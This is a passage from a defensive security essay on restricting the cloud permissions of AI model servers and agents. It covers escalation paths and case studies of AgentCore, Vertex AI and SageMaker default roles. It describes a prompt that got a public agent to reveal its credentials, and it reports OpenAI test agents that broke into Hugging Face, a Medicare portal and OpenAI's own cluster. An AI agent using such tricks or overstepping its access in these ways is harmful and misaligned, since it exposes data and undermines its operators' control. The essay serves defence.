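We stop when a round adds nothing. *TAC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a system that detects such escalations, uses essentially this calculation, but its arrows run the other way, from a role to whoever gains its permissions. *TAC* also distinguishes arrows that are already active from those that an attacker could activate with a permission it holds, while the small graph treats both alike.

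The model-server role starts with six permissions. The first round adds the release role's three, bringing the total to nine. In the same round, the release role gains the right to read customer records. The second round adds that right to the model-server role, bringing its total to ten. A third round adds nothing.

An intruder in the server can therefore replace the weights and read customer records, although the server's own policy mentions neither.

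Now the company removes `iam:PassRole`. The first arrow disappears, and the model server's effective permissions are:

E(model-server) = {read weights, pull image, write logs, send metrics, start machines}

Removing one permission cut the list from ten to five. The arrow from the release role to the records role remains, but the model server can no longer reach it.

Removing `ec2:RunInstances` instead would cut the same arrow and also leave five permissions. But one of them would be `iam:PassRole`, so the arrow would return as soon as someone let the server create a function or any other resource that can run code under a passed role. The company should remove both. If it still wants the server to start copies of itself, it can restrict `iam:PassRole` to the model-server role. The arrow then leads from that role back to itself, so the role has only its original six permissions. That is far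 better than ten, although an intruder could still start machines.

It also matters who can assume the model server's role. SRA Labs notes that anyone who can assume a role that holds `iam:PassRole` effectively holds that permission too. On Azure, Microsoft says that removing an identity from a group that gives it access may have no effect for several hours, because Azure caches the identity's tokens for around 24 hours. Microsoft suggests assigning permissions directly to the identity where that delay is unacceptable.

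Real accounts are too large to do this by hand. Hu and colleagues obtained two misconfigured accounts from a cloud security startup. The accounts averaged 204 entities and 1,854 permissions, and each contained an escalation path of at least five steps. To find the possible arrows, they reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 templates, each describing how permissions can pass between two types of entity. In 149 of these, one entity gets a second to request permissions for a third, for example by updating a deployment template that changes a function's role. A reviewer who searches policies only for actions beginning with `iam:` would miss many of these.

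NCC Group's *Principal Mapper (pmapper)* can check whether a role can perform an action, either directly or through other roles it can access. But such tools find only the escalation paths that their programmers know about. Datadog Security Labs listed 65 escalation paths on AWS in December 2025, and every open-source tool it evaluated missed the same 27. New AWS services keep adding variants. Because a model server's job is so simple, it is safer to deny it all permissions that allow escalation than to look only for documented combinations.

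### Writing to the weights, the image or the endpoint

An intruder who can replace the weights can change what the model tells every user. The altered files also remain after the server is deleted, so a company that detects the break-in and replaces the machine may unknowingly load them again.

Replacing a container image is even worse, since the image is a program. Replacing model weights can be nearly as bad, because model folders often contain code as well as numbers. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* showed that SageMaker can automatically run a Python file that comes with a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone who can write to such a folder can therefore run code in every server that later loads it. Permission to change the endpoint's configuration gives an intruder similar control, because they can point the endpoint at a different model.

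A release pipeline should write the weights, images and configuration, preferably after a person has approved the change. The server needs only read access to them. If a service saves its output, for example because a long job may finish after the client disconnects, its role can allow `s3:PutObject` on a bucket that contains only output.

Some servers need write access because they compile the model for a particular graphics processor when they first start and save the result, so that later servers start faster. An intruder could use that access to replace the compiled files, which later servers would then run. The pipeline should instead compile the model once and publish the result with the weights.

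### Secrets and encryption keys

A secret is often a password or key for a system outside the cloud provider's control, such as a payment company or a database with its own logins. The graph above would not show this access, because the provider has no record of what a password opens. If an intruder has already copied the password, removing the permission to read the secret doesn't help, and someone has to change the password.

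Permissions that seem only to list resources can also expose secrets. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of `lambda:ListFunctions`, which lists functions together with their settings, where developers often leave credentials. A model server does not need to list functions or read the settings of other services.

A model server should never hold `kms:Decrypt` on every key. On AWS, reading a file encrypted with a company's own key requires permission both to read the file and to use the key. If a server's role mistakenly covers too many storage buckets, limiting `kms:Decrypt` to the key for the weights still protects files encrypted with other keys.

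The company's model server needs no secrets and at most one key. Another service might need a token to download a model that its publisher restricts, or a certificate to prove its identity to clients. Its role can be limited to reading that one secret. The download token should go to the loader, not the serving process.

### Logs, alarms and backups

An intruder who can delete logs can remove the evidence of a break-in. Deleting alarms keeps people from noticing the break-in while it is happening, and deleting backups makes the damage harder to repair. An attacker who can do all three could destroy a company's data and leave the company unable to work out what happened.

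A model server doesn't need permission to delete logs, change their retention period, or edit alarms. `logs:PutLogEvents` is enough for it to add lines to its log. An administrator can set the retention period once and let the provider remove old lines. Only the administrator should be able to change that period, because setting it to one day would destroy nearly all of the log without any call to delete it. SageMaker's rollbacks only require reading alarms, not editing them.

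A model server has no good reason to hold permission to delete cloud data. Deleting log files when its local disk fills up takes no cloud permission. Backups belong to a separate backup service, whose identity the model server should not be able to use.

If the server lacks these permissions, an intruder can still add false lines to the server's own log, but the lines that reached the provider before the break-in remain and may show how the intruder got in.

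### Storage across the account

If a chatbot's role can read every bucket, an intruder who breaks into the chatbot can read everything the company stores in them. Permission to list buckets is less harmful, but the names alone can show an intruder which other services the company uses. Aqua Security found that several AWS services keep their scripts and templates in buckets with predictable names, such as ones beginning with `cf-templates-`. If the role can also write to every bucket, an intruder can alter these scripts to gain control over other services.

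On Google Cloud, an access scope limits the services that a virtual machine can use, but it cannot select particular buckets. A model server with the read-only storage scope can therefore still read every bucket that its service account can read. To restrict the server to its own model, the team has to restrict the service account itself.

A server that hosts many models and loads whichever one a client requests needs access to all of them, but they can share one bucket that contains nothing else. A service that searches company documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input seems to need wider access, because the documents may well be spread across the account.

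For document search, it is better for the client application to find the passages before it calls the model, because the application can identify the user and restrict the search to documents that person may read. The model server then receives the passages as ordinary text and needs no access to the documents.

### The Kubernetes API

Programs control a Kubernetes cluster through its API, which creates pods, runs commands inside them and stores secrets. The classes above separate permission to pass a role from permission to create compute, but Kubernetes largely combines the two. A pod can run under any service account in its namespace (a named subdivision of the cluster), so a workload that can create pods there can also get the access of every service account in that namespace, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. The new pod can also mount the namespace's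 secrets and storage volumes.

On a cluster, the right to create pods belongs near the top of the list of permissions a model server should never hold. An intruder who has it can normally get the AWS role of any service account in the same namespace.

Several Kubernetes permissions are stronger than their names suggest. `list` on `secrets` returns the secrets' contents as well as their names, so withholding `get` does not protect them. `get` on `nodes/proxy` sounds read-only, but it lets its holder run commands in every pod on the cluster's machines, bypassing the cluster's audit log. Anyone who can create persistent volumes, Kubernetes' storage objects, can create one that gives access to the host machine's files.

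Most model servers never call the Kubernetes API. A separate program, called a controller, creates and replaces their pods under its own identity. By default, Kubernetes nevertheless puts an API token in each pod. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` prevents this, and a server that needs a token to get cloud credentials can still mount one.

A model too large for one machine can be an exception, because its server runs in several pods that must find each other. Some software does this by listing the pods through the API, for which permission to list pods in one namespace would be enough. The pods could instead use the cluster's internal DNS, which requires no API permission. Monitoring software may request `nodes/proxy` to collect measurements. It should have its own identity and, given what that permission allows, use a narrower way to read the measurements if one exists.

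### Network rules

An outbound firewall rule may be all that prevents an intruder from sending a secret model's weights to another company's server. If the model server's role can change that rule, an intruder who controls the model server can remove it. Permission to change inbound rules could let the intruder create a new way in after the company has closed the original one, or expose an internal service to the internet.

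The server doesn't need to change network rules, because its network exists before it starts. The team that manages the network should set them through its own pipeline. On Kubernetes, the server should not be able to change labels or the rules themselves. Network rules often select their targets by label, so someone who can relabel a namespace may gain access to services that the rules were meant to block. In clusters that set pod security limits by namespace label, relabeling can also loosen those limits.

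Registering with a load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines, is a weak reason to give a model server network permissions. The load balancer can check each server's health and add it automatically, as SageMaker's health checks do for its containers. If a server must register itself, it needs permission only to add its own address to that load balancer's list, not to change a firewall.

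### Other models and agents

A model server computes answers with the weights it has loaded, so it has no inherent need to call another model. If it has permission to do so, an intruder can use expensive models on the company's account and send them conversations that users expected to stay on one server.

Calling an agent is riskier because the agent may have tools. In the graph, this would be a weaker kind of arrow, because the server doesn't receive the agent's credentials but can ask the agent to use them. The agent may comply because the request comes from inside the company, and would then be a confused deputy. What the server gains depends on what the agent can be persuaded to do, so nobody can compute it exactly, but the agent's permissions are an upper limit.

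The client application, or a separate program that coordinates several models, should make any calls to other models. The one common and reasonable exception is when a service sends each answer to a second model that checks it for harmful content. Many services do this, and it may be simplest for the server to make the call. Its role should then allow requests to that model only.

Ready-made roles can easily grant more than a server needs. Microsoft lists an Azure role that allows all actions within an Azure AI resource except managing the resource itself. A team that assigned this role to its server just for content safety checks would also give it access to speech services and OpenAI's models.

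### Where "never" is too strong

No serving design requires a server to edit its own permissions, delete its logs, disable alarms, destroy backups or rewrite the firewall. Nor does any server need to read all secrets, use all keys or read all storage, because it can be granted access by name to the ones it needs. A request for any of these permissions is almost certainly a mistake or a sign that the program does something other than serving.

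The remaining permissions do have real uses in some designs, but only because a second job shares the serving process:

- Passing a role, creating machines and creating pods are for scaling.
- Writing model files is for training or compiling.
- Assuming a role for each customer, or reading a download token, is for fetching data.
- Calling other models and agents is for coordination and tool use.

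A role shared by every program on a machine tends to accumulate the permissions any of them might need. For example, Ray, a popular framework for spreading machine-learning work over many machines, creates a default AWS role called `ray-autoscaler-v1`. Aqua Security found that this role had full access to all storage in the account, although an autoscaler doesn't need to read files to start and stop machines.

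Scaling is easy to separate from serving because the large platforms already support it. SageMaker can add machines to an endpoint, and Kubernetes can add pods, without help from the serving process. Compiling in the release pipeline is also easy. Separating data access can be harder. A small team may reasonably decide that a token broker is too much work for a service with three customers whose documents aren't sensitive, and let the server read all three folders. The team should then count all three as exposed when it assesses the damage a break-in could do.

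Moving a permission elsewhere leaves it in the account. The autoscaler still holds the right to create machines, and an intruder in the model server can influence it by sending false metrics that show heavy traffic. The autoscaler would then act as a confused deputy and start more machines. But these would be ordinary copies of the model server, under the role that an administrator chose, and only up to the configured maximum. The intruder could waste money up to that limit, but could not choose the new machines' code or give them a more powerful role.

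## What happened where default roles were too broad

Cloud providers write their ready-made roles before they know which files, images and secrets a customer will have, so these roles tend to be broad. In demonstrations that did not attack customers, security researchers have tested several of these roles by taking control of a workload and then using whatever its role allowed.

Most of this research concerns agent platforms, cloud services that run a model together with its tools. An agent gets its cloud credentials from a metadata service, as many model servers do, so an intruder on an inference service with the same role would have just as much access. The main difference is that an attacker can often reach an agent's credentials through its prompts.

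### The AgentCore starter toolkit

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its starter toolkit is a command-line program that sets up an agent in one step. It creates a runtime environment for the agent, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its container image, and an execution role. Unit 42 examined this role in an article that, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Ori Hadad published on 8 April 2026.

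Unit 42 assumed that an attacker had taken over one agent, then examined what that agent's role would let the attacker do next. The role's policy used wildcards where it could have named the agent's own resources.

| Permission | What the default role covered | What one agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing conversation memory | Every memory store in the account | Its own memory store |
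| Pulling container images | Every repository in the account | Its own repository |
| Running code in an interpreter | Every interpreter in the account | The interpreter it uses, if any |
| Invoking agents | Every agent in the account | Usually none |

A code interpreter is a sandbox where an agent can run code, and it can have its own role. If a wildcard lets an agent use every interpreter, the agent can act with the permissions of all their roles. In a graph of effective permissions, the wildcard adds an arrow from the agent's role to each interpreter's role.

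The role's wildcard permission on memory let an attacker read another agent's memory once they had the identifier of its memory store. Unit 42 found that identifier in a file inside the other agent's container image, which the attacker could download using the role's wildcard permission on images.

The wildcard also covered images of programs unrelated to agents. If the company with the 70-billion-parameter model had tried out an agent in the same account, an intruder who compromised that agent could have downloaded the model server's image, however narrow the server's own role was.

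A scoped role would have given the attacker access to only one agent's code and conversations, which would still be a serious breach for that agent's users.

A test by the security company Mitigant also supports Unit 42's finding. *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes how Mitigant gave the toolkit's role to one agent and used it to attack a second agent in the same account by four different paths.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied that the generated roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Mitigant relays advice to stop using the starter toolkit and switch to a newer AgentCore command-line tool.

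### One prompt to a public agent

Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, demonstrated the step that Unit 42 had assumed. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), its researchers sent a prompt to a publicly accessible agent with a web tool and got it to fetch its own temporary credentials from the metadata service and reveal them. This is server-side request forgery again, except that the attacker asks for the credentials in ordinary language.

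The default role then gave the researchers read, write and delete access to every other agent in the same account and region. They could download the agents' code and read users' private conversations. With write access, an attacker could also change an agent's long-term memory and so keep steering the agent after the stolen credentials expired.

If the public agent had held a role limited to its own resources, it would still have leaked its credentials, but they would have given access only to those resources.

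AWS changed the metadata service much sooner than it changed the permissions. Zenity reported its findings in December 2025, and by February 2026 AWS had moved AgentCore entirely to the newer version of the metadata service, according to SC Media. The excessive permissions remained until at least September 2026, about ten months after Unit 42's report.

According to Trend Micro, the newer version stops most request forgery but not code already running on the agent's machine. So AWS had made the credentials harder to steal, but from February to September anyone who stole them could still do as much as before.

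AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), a March security bulletin, describes another way to run code in an agent. A flaw in the starter toolkit could let an outsider insert code while the toolkit was building the agent. That code would run in the agent's runtime, presumably with access to the same role. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.1.13. Each fix closes only one route, but a narrower role would have reduced the damage from all of them, including those not yet found.

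### Two flaws in the AgentCore library

AWS also publishes a Python library for programs that use AgentCore, with a function that installs software packages in a code interpreter. The security company BeyondTrust found that a specially written package name could make this function run an attacker's command, Infosecurity Magazine reported in September 2026. The name could come from a user, a document the agent had read, or a package list in an untrusted code repository.

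AWS fixed the first flaw, CVE-2026-12530, by replacing a list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule about which names to accept. BeyondTrust then found a way around the new rule. AWS fixed this second flaw, CVE-2026-16796, in version 1.18.1 and also advised customers not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function.

Each interpreter runs in a small virtual machine, and BeyondTrust said that its isolation held. The attacker didn't need to break out, because the interpreter's credentials were available inside. An attacker could get them only if three conditions held:

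- The attacker could influence the package name.
- The program used a vulnerable version of the library.
- The customer had attached an execution role to the interpreter.

The last condition is the one a customer can remove without knowing that the flaw exists. AWS makes the role optional for interpreters, and BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* recommends leaving it out when the code doesn't need to call AWS. An interpreter that only does calculations or draws charts doesn't need one. If the interpreter has no role, an attacker could still run commands in the sandbox and see the data there, but would find no AWS credentials.

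AWS gave both flaws the same severity scores, 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 8.4 on another, but the damage to a particular customer depended on the role's permissions. An attacker could read a single folder if that was all the role allowed, or take over the account if the role had administrative rights.

Some code interpreters need data from AWS. For these, Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* suggests letting the agent call a function limited to fixed operations instead of giving the interpreter a broad role.

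BeyondTrust also points to a problem with `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess`, AWS's ready-made policy for people and programs that manage agents. The policy includes permission to run commands as root inside an agent's runtime. Anyone with that permission can obtain the agent's credentials without sending the agent a prompt, so safety training or filtering in the model can't prevent this. AWS recommends withholding the permission from anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly, but a team that attaches the full-access policy for convenience grants it anyway.

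### The default identity on Vertex AI

Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning platform, runs agents in Agent Engine. By default, Agent Engine ran the customer's code under a service agent instead of a separate service account, which let the code use permissions Google had chosen for its own service.

In Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers built and deployed a malicious agent with a tool that collected the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. Those credentials let them list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. An attacker could get a similar result by taking over a legitimate agent or by publishing a useful-looking malicious one for others to deploy.

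The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own resources. The researchers downloaded private container images that Google uses to run Agent Engine, and found deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering production images, so an attacker could read Google's code but could not use this access to tamper with other customers' agents.

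The token's default access scopes were too broad but caused no harm in the test. They covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. The agent still couldn't read anyone's mail, because that also required a permission that Google doesn't grant by default. If an administrator granted that permission, the scopes would not stop an intruder from using it.

Google advised customers to use their own service accounts. An agent that needs one bucket can then run under an account that reads only that bucket, so stolen credentials would not give access to the rest of the project's storage. Unit 42 found that ordinary customer accounts could not open Google's private images, so a custom account would probably have protected those too.

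Google also revised its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses. It changed the deployment process too, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Neither change narrows the default role, so a customer who skips the documentation could still deploy an agent with access to every bucket.

### Google's answer to XM Cyber

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber reached the same service agent, but their attacker starts inside the project with few permissions. The attacker could be a junior employee or an outsider using that employee's login.

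Someone with permission to update an agent can add code to one of its tools, and that code can collect the service agent's credentials when the tool runs. Shparaga and Hasson found that the updater needed no storage permissions of their own, because the service agent's credentials gave read access to the project's buckets, all chat sessions and the agents' stored memories.

Their second case involved Google's managed version of Ray. A user with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could open a root shell on the cluster's main machine from Google's web console. From there, the user could get the credentials of another service agent, which could read and write storage buckets and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

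Google answered that both services were working as intended, although it forwarded the report to its product team. Its answer is partly reasonable for the first case. Anyone who can change a program's code can do whatever the program can do, as Grzelak argued about SageMaker, and a provider cannot prevent that while letting customers run their own code. But customers need to know what the agent's identity can access to judge whom to trust with updates, and few would guess that it can access every bucket in the project.

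The answer is much weaker for Ray, because an administrator who gives someone a role called Viewer does not expect it to include root access and the ability to overwrite data. Restricting the service agent to the cluster's own data would have stopped a viewer from altering unrelated tables, but it would not have fixed the underlying mistake, which let a viewer take over the cluster.

Access scopes limited the damage in the Ray case. The service agent's role included permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which could have let the attacker take on one identity after another, but the token's scopes blocked requests for those tokens. In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson advised customers to restrict both the update permission and the viewer's access to clusters, since customers could not count on a fix from Google.

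### SageMaker's default role

The case closest to ordinary model serving is SageMaker. Its quick setup creates a notebook workspace for data scientists and a default execution role whose policies include `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* assumes that an attacker has gained access to one of these notebooks. By default, the notebook can also connect to the internet, which makes it easier to control from outside and to copy data out.

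The security company's researchers found that the role allowed them to:

- Read and write files in every storage bucket in the account, including buckets used by other teams.
- List every stored secret and read those that had a certain prefix in their name or a SageMaker tag. Of the three secrets they tried, they could read two.
- Download any container image. One contained a database username and password.
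- Create a user in an application's login system and add that user to its administrators. In the test account, this group also had an AWS role that could manage identities and machines.

The researchers then moved from the notebook to a model server. They uploaded an altered container image, deployed it as a SageMaker endpoint and got a shell inside the container. The role also allowed updates to existing endpoints, so an attacker could have replaced a model that customers were already using.

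A team can give its model server the same powers by passing the default role when it creates the model. The endpoint will work, since the role includes everything a model server needs. An intruder in the server could not read secrets, change an image or do anything to an endpoint under the 70-billion-parameter model's narrow role.

AWS later narrowed the storage policy, but only for new roles. Older roles keep the broader access until someone edits them, presumably because removing permissions from a role in use could break whatever depends on it. A company can therefore read AWS's current documentation, see a reasonable default, and still be running a server under the old one. It should inspect the roles in its own account, including any that the AgentCore toolkit created before September 2026.

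SentinelOne says that the full-access policy works as intended and that AWS recommends the most restrictive policy that suits the job. In practice, the customer has to write that policy.

### How common broad defaults are

Of the organisations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, Google's notebook product, 77% had at least one notebook running under the default Compute Engine service account, which may hold the Editor role. The figure comes from the security company Tenable, according to CRN India's *77% of the organisations that have GCP Vertex AI Workbench set up*.

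The 77% is the share of organisations with at least one notebook that uses the default account, so a company with 200 notebooks is included even if only one uses it. The share of notebooks with the default account could be far lower, and the figure doesn't cover endpoints that serve models. Tenable also sells products that find this kind of problem, which gives it a reason to choose a striking measure. Still, the figure suggests that many organisations leave the default in place at least once.

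Tenable also found that 70% of AI workloads on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud had at least one unfixed critical vulnerability, compared with 50% of other workloads. The 70% can't be multiplied by the percentage for broad roles to estimate how many workloads have both problems, because the two figures count different things and the problems may well occur together.

Neither figure measures how many production model servers run under broad roles. A company can check its own servers by listing the role attached to each endpoint.

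### Attacks on exposed AI applications

For about a month from 3 October 2026, attackers used AI agents to search the internet for exposed AI applications and steal the API keys stored in them, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon discovered the campaign when the agents sent its decoy servers requests containing records of the agents' work.

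Many of the targets were gateways, programs such as LiteLLM that forward requests to models from several companies. A gateway is valuable to attackers because it may store a key for each company. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran their own agents, which then searched for more keys.

The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon stressed that the attackers had not necessarily broken into all of them. It notified AWS customers who might be affected.

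Most of this campaign had little to do with cloud roles. The attackers wanted keys for calling models, and a narrow AWS role doesn't protect a key that a gateway keeps in its own configuration. A spending limit on each key would have reduced the losses.

The attackers also sought cloud credentials. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* mentions attempts to reach cloud metadata services through request forgery, the same general method Zenity used on AgentCore. The attackers also targeted Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, so they were interested in model servers as well as gateways. It is unclear whether any of the metadata attempts succeeded, because Amazon could not verify every result in the agents' records.

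In a related incident that Cloudflare investigated, attackers obtained a token that covered a whole account and had no limit on how often or from where someone could use it. Cloudflare saw about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, but did not confirm that any returned data. The token came from a software build and deployment system. If the token had allowed only deployment, those requests would have failed.

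The attackers in Amazon's report told their agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could access, so a credential with narrow permissions would have ranked low.

### Why providers ship broad defaults

Providers have a reasonable argument for defaults that work immediately. Before developers can test whether an agent is useful, they have to set up machines, storage, logins and permissions. Techzine's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore gets managed harness and CLI for AI agents* quotes an executive at VTEX, an AgentCore customer, who says a newer version of the setup cut the time to test an idea from days to minutes. If each attempt failed on a missing permission, many developers would give up or grant the agent full access.

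A broad role also does little harm in an account that contains nothing else. If there is only one agent, access to every agent's memory exposes only that agent's memory. This supports AWS's position that the toolkit's roles are acceptable for development.

The risk arises when an experiment succeeds and the developer moves the agent to production with the same role. Nothing fails, so the developer may not see AWS's warning, which is in documentation that people tend to read when something breaks. A company can reduce this risk by keeping experiments in a separate account, so that an agent needs a new role when it moves to production.

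The argument from convenience is also weak for the AgentCore toolkit. The toolkit creates the agent's memory store and image repository, so it already has their names. It could have written those names into the role's policy instead of wildcards, with no extra work for the developer.

Storage was a harder problem for Google because it cannot know in advance which buckets an agent will need. Without default access to customer buckets, some agents would fail the first time they tried to read a file. The developer would then have to spend a few minutes naming the bucket, a decision only the customer can make.

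AWS has since moved towards narrower access for agents. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs require fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). AWS then announced IAM for Agents, a product that gives every agent its own verifiable identity, at its annual conference, as ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports.

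Separate identities let each agent have different permissions, but someone still has to choose those permissions. The starter toolkit could already create an execution role for the agent it deployed, but that role exposed the other agents because its policy covered their resources too.

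## Why removing access comes before detecting misuse

Choosing narrow permissions takes work, so a company might prefer to keep a broad role and set alarms for its misuse. The model server would keep every permission it needs, and an administrator could shut out an intruder whenever an alarm went off.

The argument against relying on detection is that an intruder can finish before anyone responds, most alarms about permitted actions are false, and some damage can't be repaired. Each point is true in some cases and weaker in others, and there are also good objections to relying only on removing access.

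### Eight minutes to administrator

On 28 November 2025, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker take over an AWS account. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed the attack from the account's CloudTrail logs.

The attacker found a user's credentials in public storage buckets, next to data for AI models. The victim had probably created this user to automate work with Bedrock. The user could read settings across the account and replace the code of Lambda functions. One of those functions ran under a role with administrative rights, and the attacker replaced its code with a script that created new access keys for an administrator and returned them in the function's output. The attacker didn't need `iam:PassRole` because the function already had its role.

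| Hours and minutes after the theft | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 0:06 | Failed to assume roles called `admin` and `Administrator`, but assumed three others |
| 0:08 | Replaced the function's code |
| 0:11 | Used the administrator's new keys to create another administrator |
| 0:58 | Began calling Bedrock models at the victim's expense |
| 1:05 to 1:35 | Searched secrets, storage, databases and SageMaker |
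| 1:42 | Tried to start expensive machines, and succeeded with one |
| 1:51 | Lost access |

The failed attempts at six minutes were an early sign of an intruder, but someone would have had to receive an alarm and act on it within two minutes to stop the attacker from replacing the function's code.

However, the attacker needed eight minutes just to gain administrator access, and much of the damage came later. The attacker created the new administrator at 0:11 and didn't call a model until 0:58. A team that had fully shut the attacker out within 45 minutes could have prevented the model charges, the later searches and the expensive machine.

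The early escalation still made the response much harder. At 0:05, the victim could have ended the attack by disabling one user. By the end, the attacker had used six roles and five users, and the victim had to find them all.

The attack's speed, the style of the code and some apparently invented account numbers led Brucato and Clark to think the attacker used a language model throughout. If so, such attacks may get faster as models improve.

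The victim could have closed this route by allowing the compromised user to change only certain harmless functions, or by giving the powerful function a role with fewer permissions. The attacker had already assumed three other roles but still went through the function, which suggests that those roles had no administrative rights. Sysdig's first recommendation is least privilege, even though the company sells detection software.

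### How quickly logs and alerts arrive

An alarm usually can't go off until the provider has recorded the call and delivered the record. CloudTrail delivers logs about five minutes after a call on average, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, but AWS doesn't guarantee this.

Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long CloudTrail took to deliver events in the accounts of Tracebit, which sells decoys for catching intruders. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. Delays may differ in other companies' accounts.

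Cox also found that in a region (one of the provider's geographic areas) with little activity, nearly every event took five minutes. He would therefore choose a rarely used region if he wanted to hide a call for as long as possible. A company can prevent this by blocking the regions it doesn't use.

Threat alerts add further delays. AWS's *Processing GuardDuty findings with Amazon EventBridge* says that GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, sends new alerts in near real time, but this excludes the time GuardDuty takes to generate them. Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* says an alert generally appears less than 15 minutes after the log entry. Rules that connect several events can be slower. Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays* recommends running them every ten minutes or every hour, depending on the period they cover. The Azure figures below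 come from Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese regions.

| Provider | What arrives | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Log of an API call | About 5 minutes on average |
| AWS | New threat alert | Near real time after GuardDuty generates it |
| AWS | Repeats of the same alert | Grouped over 6 hours by default |
| Google Cloud | Threat alert based on one log entry | Generally under 15 minutes |
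| Google Cloud | Alert from a rule that connects several events | The rule runs every 10 minutes or every hour |
| Azure | Activity log, which records changes to resources | 3 to 20 minutes |
| Azure | Resource log, which records the use of a resource | 3 to 10 minutes |

These figures cover different parts of the process, so they don't show which provider is fastest, but they can be compared with the attack Sysdig observed. With a five-minute delay, the record of the failed attempts would have arrived at minute 11, just as the attacker was creating another administrator. An alert that took 15 minutes would have arrived at minute 21. Someone would then have had to read it, decide it was real and disable the right identities.

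A permission check has no such delay, because the provider checks each request before carrying it out.

### Misuse that went unnoticed for weeks

Providers' delays matter only if someone is watching for the right thing. Three cases from 2026 took far longer to discover.

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

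On 18 June, another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government's systems had not detected it either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

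Both OpenAI cases concern what the agents could reach over the network rather than a cloud identity's permissions. A narrower cloud role at OpenAI would not have kept an agent out of a public website in Australia. The cases are relevant here mainly because they show how long misuse can go unnoticed. According to Willison, however, OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own computing cluster, where they took credentials from the metadata service and exploited service accounts with too many permissions. Narrower permissions for those accounts could have limited that part of the attack.

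The third case involves a stolen key for calling AI models. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests such models, ran agents on a personal cloud machine. METR (2026) reports that a flaw in the researcher's application silently turned off its login check. In March, an attacker found the machine, asked an agent there for its API key and used the key for about three weeks. The usage was worth roughly $600,000, although the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

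The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data. METR found no sign that the attacker got anything else. Narrow access therefore limited the damage during the three weeks when detection failed, but it did not limit the spending.

### Why most alarms on permitted actions are false

When a role permits an action, a detector has to use context to tell hostile uses from legitimate ones. This is hard because the calls can be identical. A model server reads its weights when it starts, and an attacker who takes over the server can make the same request to steal them.

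Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains this with a medical test. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

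The same calculation applies to alarms. Let I mean that a call is hostile and A that it sets off an alarm. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

P(I) is the base rate, the share of all calls that are hostile. P(A | I) is the share of hostile calls that the detector flags, and P(A | not I) is the share of harmless calls that it flags.

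Suppose a company's programs make 5 million cloud calls in a day, 200 of them hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile calls and flags 0.01% of the harmless ones.

- True alarms: 200 × 0.99 = 198
- False alarms: 4,999,800 × 0.0001 ≈ 500

About 28% of that day's alarms are real, which a security team might accept. But most days have no attack. If an attack happens on one day in 1,000, the team receives about 500,000 false alarms over those 1,000 days and the same 198 true ones, or roughly 2,500 false alarms for every true one.

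The company would have to cut false alarms, since even a perfect detection rate would add only two true ones. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one call in 25 million, or one every five days.

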